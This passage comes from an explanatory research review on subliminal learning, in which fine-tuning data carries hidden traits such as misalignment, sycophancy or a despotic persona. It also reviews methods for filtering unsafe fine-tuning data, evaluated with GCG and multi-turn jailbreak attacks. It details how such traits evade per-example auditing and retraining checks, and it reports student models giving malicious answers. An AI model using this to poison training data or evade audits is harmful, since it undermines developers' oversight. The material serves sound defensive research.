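Chance alone would rarely have put more than 5% of the runs above every control, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. But without one, most runs showed no clear transfer and the typical gain was tiny. The shares of runs above every control also come from sweeps over many training settings, so they can't be used to predict the result of any particular setting.

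### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They start from the observation that one can assign a vector to each system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and another to each pair of a user's prompt and an answer, so that the dot product of the two is roughly the log-probability of the answer under those instructions. Vectors with about 10,000 dimensions are enough for a good approximation, which is very few compared with the number of possible texts.

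The direction for an instruction such as "you love owls" is then the difference between its vector and the vector for no instruction. Answers that the instruction makes more probable point slightly along this direction, and answers that it makes less probable point slightly against it. Most answers have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all have a nonzero correlation with this direction.

Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, so it moves the model's default vector towards the sum of their vectors. If that sum leans towards owls, the model will behave somewhat as if it had received the instruction. This step depends on fine-tuning mostly moving the default vector and leaving the answers' vectors where they were, an assumption that Syla and Li (2026) list in lecture notes with the same title as the paper.

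The number lists fit this account because a teacher model generated them under an instruction. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that text sampled under an instruction is, on average, at least as probable with the instruction as without it, though individual texts can be less probable.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives a related account, in which the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's hidden states, and the student learns a similar vector. This account predicts which traits will spread. In a test of 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector directly did not change the model's preference for four of them, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

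### A clear total from unclear examples

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples that lie, on average, 0.05 standard deviations further along the owl direction than neutral examples. The shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. Random differences between examples partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of examples, to √10,000 = 100. The dataset's total is therefore 500/100 = 5 standard deviations above the total expected from neutral data.

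A single example reveals almost nothing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC for telling one shifted example from one neutral example is 0.514, barely better than guessing. It rises when an auditor adds up the scores of many examples and compares whole sets:

| Examples per set | Shift of the total (standard deviations) | AUC for telling the sets apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
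| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.9998 |

Such a shift could be as simple as a preference for one number. If a neutral model chooses equally often between 7 and 3, and the teacher chooses 7 in 52.5% of cases, the shift is 0.05 standard deviations. Over 10,000 choices, the teacher writes about 5,250 sevens, while a neutral model would write 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The excess is detectable in the total, although no individual 7 looks suspicious.

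Tang and colleagues tested whether frequencies like these carry the trait. They counted how often a teacher began its answers with each number, then built lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect, even though they kept none of the teacher's ordering. In OLMo models they passed on only 5% to 36%, and similar changes had removed most of the effect in earlier tests with chat models. Frequencies are therefore one of several features that carry the trait.

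The arithmetic assumes that the random differences between examples are independent. A correlation of just 0.001 between them would reduce the shift of the total from 5 standard deviations to 1.5. Examples that one model writes in answer to similar prompts probably share some quirks, so a real dataset may need more examples than the table suggests.

Liu and colleagues predicted the effect of training on groups of examples much better than the effect of training on single examples. They scored each number list by how much more probable it was under the trait instruction than under neutral ones. When they took one training step on each of 1,000 lists, the correlation between a list's score and how far the model moved along the trait direction was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they instead sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation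 between average score and movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

Some of this increase is automatic, because averaging removes noise. Each of the higher correlations also rests on only ten runs. In a separate experiment on behaviour, Liu and colleagues sorted lists by score into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each group. With Qwen, students trained on higher-scoring lists showed a much stronger preference for owls. With Llama, only the student trained on the top group stood out in its preference for owls, and students from different groups hardly differed in how often they gave malicious answers.

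This limits what an auditor can achieve by reading or scoring examples one at a time. In a dataset that is half shifted and half neutral, removing the top-scoring fifth would take 20.7% of the shifted examples and 19.3% of the neutral ones. Someone who reviewed the removed examples would see no pattern, and might conclude that the dataset was clean even though its examples, added together, had an obvious direction.

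### Traits from ordinary preference data

If weak correlations are enough, no teacher has to write the data. An existing dataset should already contain examples that lean slightly towards almost any trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Their logit-linear score measures how much an instruction would strengthen a model's preference for the better answer:

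score = [log P(better | prompt, instruction) − log P(worse | prompt, instruction)] − [log P(better | prompt) − log P(worse | prompt)]

Suppose the better answer has a log-probability of −40 without the instruction and the worse one −42, a gap of 2. With the instruction the values are −41 and −43.3, a gap of 2.3, so the score is 0.3. The instruction makes both answers less probable, but it lowers the better one's log-probability by less. In vector terms, the score is the dot product of the instruction's direction with the difference between the two answers. As in two-sided anchoring, the subtraction cancels much of what the answers have in common. Aden-Ali and colleagues therefore expect preference data to work better than single answers, because its differences point in more varied directions.

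Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, describes the experiment in a talk, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The data were Tulu 2.5, a standard collection for training helpful assistants. The researchers scored the pairs with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, kept the top tenth and removed any that related directly to the trait. They then trained models on what was left and tested them without the instruction. Three kinds of behaviour appeared:

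- The models brought up a particular animal in answers to general-knowledge questions. One answer about budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes".
- They replied in a foreign language, although all the training text was in English.
- They took on the persona of a despotic ruler and gave misaligned answers.

The theory predicts that a selected subset will also affect other models with similar vectors, and this happened across different architectures. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) confirmed it in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. Training on each selection strengthened the corresponding trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on random pairs.

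Number lists rarely have much effect on unrelated models, so ordinary text probably carries something that number lists lack, possibly faint traces of meaning. Feng and colleagues discuss a similar experiment in which a teacher model with a favourite country or politician answers everyday questions, and the researchers delete every answer that seems to refer to that favourite. The preference still spreads to other model families, but people and language models can often identify it by reading the remaining answers. Subsets selected for sycophancy could contain similar traces, such as slightly more agreeable answers. If so, a careful reader might detect part of the signal, at least after reading many examples together.

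A theorem also supports the method, but it covers less than the experiments found. It shows that training on the selected pairs changes the model's preferences among those pairs in a way that correlates with the effect of the instruction. It does not predict behaviour on other prompts, such as how often the model will mention elephants when someone asks about budgeting, so this has to be tested by experiment.

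### Recovering the trait as text

Adding up scores reveals a trait only if someone has already named it, because the score needs an instruction to compare with. An auditor could check a dataset against 1,000 candidate traits. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about one would exceed it by chance, which is manageable. But a trait that isn't on the list would go unnoticed however strong it was.

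In September 2026, Hu and colleagues introduced a method, SALVE, that doesn't need a list. It turns fine-tuning around. Instead of changing the model's parameters to fit the data, it keeps them fixed and looks for the system prompt that would make the data most probable. If an instructed model wrote the data, the best possible prompt is in theory the original instruction. The method has three steps:

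1. Put a block of adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and use gradient descent to find the values that make the training data most probable.
2. With these vectors in place, ask the model to state its system prompt.
3. Build up the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that make the data most probable when they serve as an actual prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested this method on lists of numbers from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered text named the right animal. For the cat data, it described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven methods that search for the words directly never named the animal. An older method that shares this method's first two steps named it 17 times, so those steps probably matter most.

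The recovered prompts had an effect close to that of the originals. The average loss on the number lists was 0.516 with the model's usual prompt, 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.437 with SALVE's text. SALVE's text therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement that the true instruction did.

The method also identified the animal for two Llama models whose students had barely changed after the usual training. The preference did appear in these students when Hu and colleagues trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors, so the trait was in the data. A retraining test that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

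Hu and colleagues recovered text from the preference data selected for sycophancy and misalignment, then asked another language model to guess from that text how training would change behaviour. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three attempts at recovery produced text from which the guessing model could usually identify the trait. It almost never guessed correctly from text recovered from random pairs.

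The recovered text isn't always reliable. One prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, but also strong views on carbohydrates. A single prompt can express much less than a model can learn from fine-tuning, so it may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a trait, and a trait that arises by accident might be weaker.

### Rare tokens and reworded prompts

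A trait spread over many examples may still depend on only a few tokens in each. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, compares what teacher models with different animal preferences would write next at each point in a list. The models differed at only about 5% to 18% of positions. Student models trained only on the tokens at these positions, called divergence tokens, still acquired the teacher's preference, while those trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

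This matters for data attribution because most methods score whole examples. If a tenth of the tokens carry the trait, averaging over all of them dilutes the signal with nine times as much irrelevant text. An auditor can't simply score the divergence tokens, because finding them requires a teacher with the trait and others without it. The auditor would again have to know what to look for.

Schrodi and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It was mostly suppressed by rewording the prompts, even though the same biased teacher wrote the answers, and by mixing number lists from two different models with the same preference. But Liu and colleagues cite other research in which traits survived the rewriting of the data, so rewording is not a dependable remedy.

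### Why restraint in training strengthens the effect

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that regularisation, which limits how freely training can change a model, increases unintended side effects, although it would seem a natural defence against them. The student that named the cat 87% of the time had trained with the smallest possible low-rank adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction. A student that trained all its parameters on the same 25,800 lists named the cat 3% of the time.

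Other forms of regularisation had the same effect. A large adapter trained on 10,000 lists barely picked up the preference, but penalising the size of its weights made the preference about as strong as in a much smaller adapter. In logit-linear selection, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model also strengthened the trait.

More data had a similar effect, as long as the examples were new. With 500,000 different lists, adapters of every size developed a strong preference, and so did students whose parameters were all trained. Training large adapters on the same 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than training them on 25,800 lists twice.

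Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions. A model with many free parameters and few examples can memorise the lists one by one. A model that can't do this may find it easiest to make one change that makes thousands of lists slightly more probable, which is to adopt the teacher's love of cats. This fits the idea of a shared direction, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis, and they mostly studied simple preferences. More complex traits may need larger adapters.

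Differences in training method also explain some disagreements between earlier studies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Feng et al. and Tang et al. both produced it with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate.

A training penalty can suppress a trait if it targets the right direction. Liu and colleagues penalised only movement along the trait direction, which cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. This defence again requires knowing the trait in advance.

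Tests can also miss a trait because of the questions asked or the training method used. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the model's name, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. A developer who tested the 25,800 lists by training all of a model's parameters would have seen almost no effect, and could then have released the data to users who train small adapters to save memory.

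## Filtering whole fine-tuning datasets

Fine-tuning on a few hundred high-scoring examples can show that they damage a model. A developer with a real training mixture instead wants to delete the damaging examples and train on the rest, so that the model is harder to misuse and just as capable. This is a more demanding test of a score, because the damage may come from more examples than the developer can remove without making the model less capable.

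In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a popular open collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples that includes conversations, mathematics, code and refusals of harmful requests. Their version, SafeTulu, leaves out the fifth of the data whose gradients most resemble those of unsafe answers.

### Gradients for a million examples

Their scoring method, SimpleLoRIF, stores gradients in LoRIF's compressed form but drops the curvature correction and computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. Software computes gradients backwards from the output, so it can stop after those four blocks and skip most of the computation.

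Reddy and colleagues used a mathematics test to choose the number of blocks. They measured how well a test problem's gradient similarity to the training data predicted that the model would newly solve the problem after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight blocks added little. Using only a few blocks therefore seems to lose little accuracy, but the signal was modest even with more blocks, and the test did not involve safety.

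For Tulu 3, they computed the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The reference set was 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset that pairs prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They clustered these unsafe answers, scored each Tulu example by its gradient similarity to the nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%.

This score uses no safe reference set, although rankings made without one came out reversed in He and colleagues' experiments. It may have worked here because the reference set it does use is larger and more varied, or because it uses whole answers instead of their first ten tokens. Reddy and colleagues did not test a version of their score that also used a safe set, so we can't tell whether either explanation is right.

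### How much safer the models became

They trained three small models on SafeTulu and later a larger one, with three random seeds each. They then tested the models with an attack called GCG, which appends to each harmful request a string of characters optimised to make that particular model comply. These are the attack success rates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
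|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% (0.7) | 38.0% (1.5) | 48.3% (0.3) | 11.7% (0.3) |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% (2.1) | 40.0% (0.6) | 48.0% (1.0) | 9.7% (0.7) |
| 20% removed by a judge model | 47.3% (1.2) | 39.0% (1.6) | 46.3% (2.3) | 8.7% (0.7) |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% (2.6) | 35.3% (2.0) | 49.0% (1.2) | 9.3% (0.7) |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% (1.5) | 30.3% (0.3) | 41.3% (2.4) | 7.0% (0.6) |

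Reddy and colleagues summarise the improvement as "up to 22%", which is a relative reduction. Qwen's rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is 22% of 47.7%. The relative reduction was 20% for Llama 3.2 and 14% for Olmo. It was 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model started from a much lower rate. Removing random examples lowered its rate from 11.7% to 9.7%, so choosing the examples by gradient accounts for only the remaining 2.7 points.

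The second attack, ActorBreaker, starts with innocent questions and builds up to a harmful request over several turns. SafeTulu lowered its success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, to between 36.3% and 43.3%. Each of these small differences is uncertain because there were only three runs per model, but SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for all four models on both attacks. The result also depends heavily on the test. After training on SafeTulu, the larger model resisted 93% of GCG attacks, but 37.7% of ActorBreaker attacks still succeeded.

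Most of the earlier fine-tuning experiments counted how often a model answers plainly worded harmful requests. Neither attack measures this, so the numbers aren't comparable. The results also don't include the models' rates before they trained on Tulu 3, so it is unclear how much of the damage from fine-tuning the filter prevents.

On six capability tests covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, code and medicine, filtering lowered the scores of the two Llama models and Olmo by at most one point compared with training on all the data. Qwen gained several points, but it also gained on every test when the researchers removed random examples instead. This is probably because one or more of the runs on the full data went badly, since their scores varied widely. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a loss. For example, the smaller Llama got about 20% on a multiple-choice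 medical exam, roughly what guessing would give.

The models trained on SafeTulu refused harmless requests about as often as before, so they did not become safer simply by refusing more of everything.

### A judge that reads the text

The judge model in the table, Qwen 3 8B, read every prompt and answer in Tulu 3 and graded them from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The researchers then removed the worst-graded 20%, which barely helped the three small models. This looks like strong evidence that gradients reveal something a reader of the text would miss.

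Random tie-breaking may be a simpler explanation. Tulu 3 contains little openly unsafe text, so the judge probably gave most examples the same lowest grade, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. This fits the judge's removal rates, which were between 15.4% and 15.7% for each of seven quite different subsets, including mathematics, code and tables. If the judge graded 5.4% of all the examples as at least slightly unsafe, filling the rest of the quota would take a random 15.4% of the others, and nearly three quarters of the removals would be random. Reddy and colleagues instead take the uniform rates as a sign that a judge can't distinguish examples that look alike on the surface.

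They also varied the share of data removed for Llama 3.2 1B. These are the GCG success rates:

| Share removed | Judge model | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% (1.5) | 38.0% (1.5) |
| 5% | 36.3% (1.9) | 35.0% (1.5) |
| 10% | 35.0% (1.5) | 33.7% (1.2) |
| 20% | 39.0% (1.6) | 30.3% (0.3) |
| 40% | 43.0% (2.5) | 39.0% (0.6) |

With 5% of the data removed, almost all of the judge's removals would be examples it had flagged, and the two methods did about equally well. Gradients did better only at 20%, when the judge had probably run out of examples to flag. If so, the advantage of a gradient score is that it can still rank the examples that look harmless, and this evidence suggests the ranking is informative for about the first fifth of the data. By 40% the benefit had gone. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the filter is by then removing data that supports safety.

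A judge works better when the damaging examples are openly unsafe. In *DATE-LM*, the classifier Llama Guard 3 handled added refusals better than any attribution method. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined a classifier with attribution in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They hid 97 unsafe examples from one source, or 65 from another, among about 41,600 ordinary conversations and some refusals. Llama Guard flagged fewer than 200 candidates, people removed the false positives, and the confirmed examples became the reference set for a gradient search. Using the model's own unsafe answers as the reference had worked poorly, because a long answer contains many harmless words and only a few unsafe ones. The combined method's average precision was up to 7.5% higher than the best classifier's.

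### What the filter threw away

SafeTulu's filter removed very different shares of Tulu 3's subsets. It removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of the three mathematics subsets. To see what the removed examples had in common, Reddy and colleagues compared word frequencies in the removed and retained examples of each subset. In one mathematics subset, examples in which a Python program crashed with an error message were 1.7 times as likely to be removed as the average example. Simple requests to write a Python function and word problems that work through a sum in prose were also over-represented among the removed examples. The filter tended to keep problems that required algebra or calculus.

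Short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately. The researchers rightly call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", because they did not train any model with just one kind of example removed, such as the crashed programs. Length may also have influenced which examples were removed. The removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the retained ones in six of eleven major subsets, and gradient scores have been biased towards short texts before.

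The filter removed English conversations more often than those in other languages. This is surprising because fine-tuning on translated data can weaken refusals more than fine-tuning on English data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu's multilingual data may be very clean. But the unsafe reference answers were in English, so English examples may resemble them partly because they share a language.

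The filter removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two large Tulu 3 subsets that teach models how to respond to harmful requests, about twice the average rate. One removed example was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. Scoring examples without a safe reference set can easily lead to this mistake. The models still became safer, but keeping the refusals might have made them safer still, which would be easy to test.

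### Learning the ranking instead of computing it

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for each training example so that a model trained on the weighted data also does well on a separate set of safe examples. In the full version, one copy of the model trains on both the safe data and the weighted data, and a second copy trains only on the weighted data. If the first copy has a higher loss on an example than the second, the example conflicts with the safe data and loses weight.

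To save memory, the main experiments left out the second copy and lowered examples' weights based only on the first copy's loss. An example can therefore lose weight merely because it is hard to predict.

Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and trained a model on the 80% that SEAL ranked highest. GPT-4 then compared that model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the examples. For Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a model trained on a random selection. These win rates don't measure how many harmful requests the model would answer.

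About a fifth of that mixture was potentially unsafe, so the filter had obvious examples to remove. When Shen and colleagues used ordinary data instead and removed 10% of it, the benefit nearly disappeared. The win rate on the same harmful requests was 52.6% with SEAL and 53.5% with random selection.

The amount of training also matters. On the mixture with unsafe examples, keeping a random 20% improved the safety of another model, Merlinite-7B, by 15.2 points. Keeping the 20% ranked highest by SEAL improved it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on the model used for ranking. SEAL did better than random selection only when 80% of the examples were kept, with gains of 15.7 to 19.1 points compared with 5.0. Training on a small subset may therefore make a model safer whichever examples the subset contains.

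### Filtering with a compliance direction

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the projection difference along a compliance direction, extracted from 100 harmful requests, each paired with one compliant answer and one refusal. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt takes too long, so the method uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt as a stand-in.

They then filtered 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removing the top 20%. These are the success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, for DataShield, SEAL and LARF, the two-sided hidden-state method:

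| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 43.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 47.0% |

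The table leaves out Qwen2.5 on Dolly because its published figures without filtering are identical to another method's figures for Llama 3, probably due to a copying error.

Filtering greatly reduces the rate of harmful answers, but the rate can remain high. After training on filtered Dolly data, Llama 3 still answered 60% of the harmful requests, nearly five times its rate before fine-tuning. With filtered Alpaca data, the same model stayed close to its original rate, but unfiltered Alpaca had raised that rate only slightly.

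Zhang and colleagues did not report the effect of removing 2,000 random examples, or whether the filtered models were still good at ordinary tasks. Li, Li and colleagues measured both when they introduced LARF. They removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from sets of code, medical questions and mathematics, for three models. Compared with random removal, LARF lowered the success rate on DirectHarm4 by 0 to 6 points, or 2.7 on average. Performance on the tasks barely changed. The effect was clearest for code and nearly absent for mathematics, so a filter that helps a lot on a general mixture may do little for specialised data.

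In Dolly, DataShield gave high scores mostly to open-ended questions with long answers, and low scores to tasks such as classifying a text or extracting a fact from it. LARF also tends to select long, point-by-point answers, whereas SafeTulu's filter tended to remove short, direct ones. The datasets differ, but it is hard to attribute both patterns to a single cause. Long lists and short answers might each make a model more likely to comply, or each pattern might come partly from the scoring method.

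Some of the "benign" data was also not entirely harmless. One of DataShield's top-ranked Dolly examples explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. When Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Llama Guard and trained on its top 1,000 examples, success rates on the HarmBench requests reached 84.5% for Llama 3 and 83.5% for Qwen2.5, close to DataShield's 86.5% and 88.0%. For Llama 3.1, the rate was only 38.0%, against 85.0% with DataShield. A content classifier can therefore sometimes find much of the damaging data. It was much worse at finding safe data. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard ranked least unsafe gave a success rate of 54.5%, compared with 0% for DataShield's lowest-scoring examples.

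### Screening real conversations for a trait

A developer may want to protect behaviours other than refusal. Kowal and colleagues looked for data that makes a model more "evil" in the OpenAssistant collection, which contains over 10,000 branching conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the collection is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a model without chat training, on the English part raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

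They then ranked the data with four attribution methods and trained a model on only the examples ranked safest. The vector filter, the simplest of the four, gave the best result. When trained on the safest 5% of the data, the model again scored 67 on conversation, and its evil score was 0.8.

This is encouraging for such a fast method, but there was little harm to remove, since the untrained and fully trained models score less than two points apart on a 100-point scale. Using 5% of the data also means a twentieth of the training, which by itself would keep a model closer to its starting score. The other 95% added nothing to the conversation score, but this may be due more to the test than to the data.

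The conditions also suited the vector filter because toxic conversations resemble the trait a model learns from them. The same filter had sometimes failed on mathematics mistakes, which lack this resemblance.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already applied the projection difference to real chat data in 2025 to predict which examples would strengthen a trait. Both scores require someone to name the trait first. *Knowingly Wrong* calls a failure nobody anticipated "the case that matters for screening data in the wild".

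### Computing time and smaller models

Gradient-based filtering used to be too slow for large data mixtures. On 10,000 Alpaca examples, Zhang et al. measured 10 minutes for LARF, 30 minutes for DataShield and 3.5 hours for the gradient method of He et al., each on one GPU. SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs.

SimpleLoRIF processed about 115,000 examples per GPU-hour, roughly twice LARF's rate, but it ran on faster GPUs and used a model with a thirteenth as many parameters. Much of its speed probably comes from the smaller model.

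The small model was good enough for SafeTulu, and its ranking transferred to models from other families and to one 13 times its size. A small model may not be good enough for subtler data. Reddy and colleagues used the original Qwen2.5-Coder models to separate insecure code from secure code. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.507, about the same as guessing. The AUC rose to 0.590 at 14 billion parameters but fell to 0.552 at 32 billion, so a filter like SafeTulu's would probably let insecure code through.

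The choice of reference set limits all these filters. Reddy and colleagues tried only SafeRLHF and did not test for particular behaviours such as sycophancy. Li, Li and colleagues say that LARF's results depend on the quality of its reference examples, and that filtering alone can't fully prevent the damage. They recommend combining filtering with training methods that protect safety.

### Adding safety examples instead

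A developer can also add examples of refusals instead of filtering the data. Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches. For Llama 3, adding refusals amounting to 2% or 3% of the data gave a win rate of 64.5% on harmful requests, filtering with SEAL gave 69.3%, and doing both gave 77.3%. For Merlinite-7B, adding refusals did slightly better than SEAL (62.9% against 61.5%), and doing both gave 64.9%.

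Adding refusal examples requires no scores and discards no useful data, but Reddy and colleagues did not include it among their baselines. Tulu 3 already contains many refusals, so a few thousand more might achieve little. Nobody has checked whether adding them would do as much as removing 188,000 examples.
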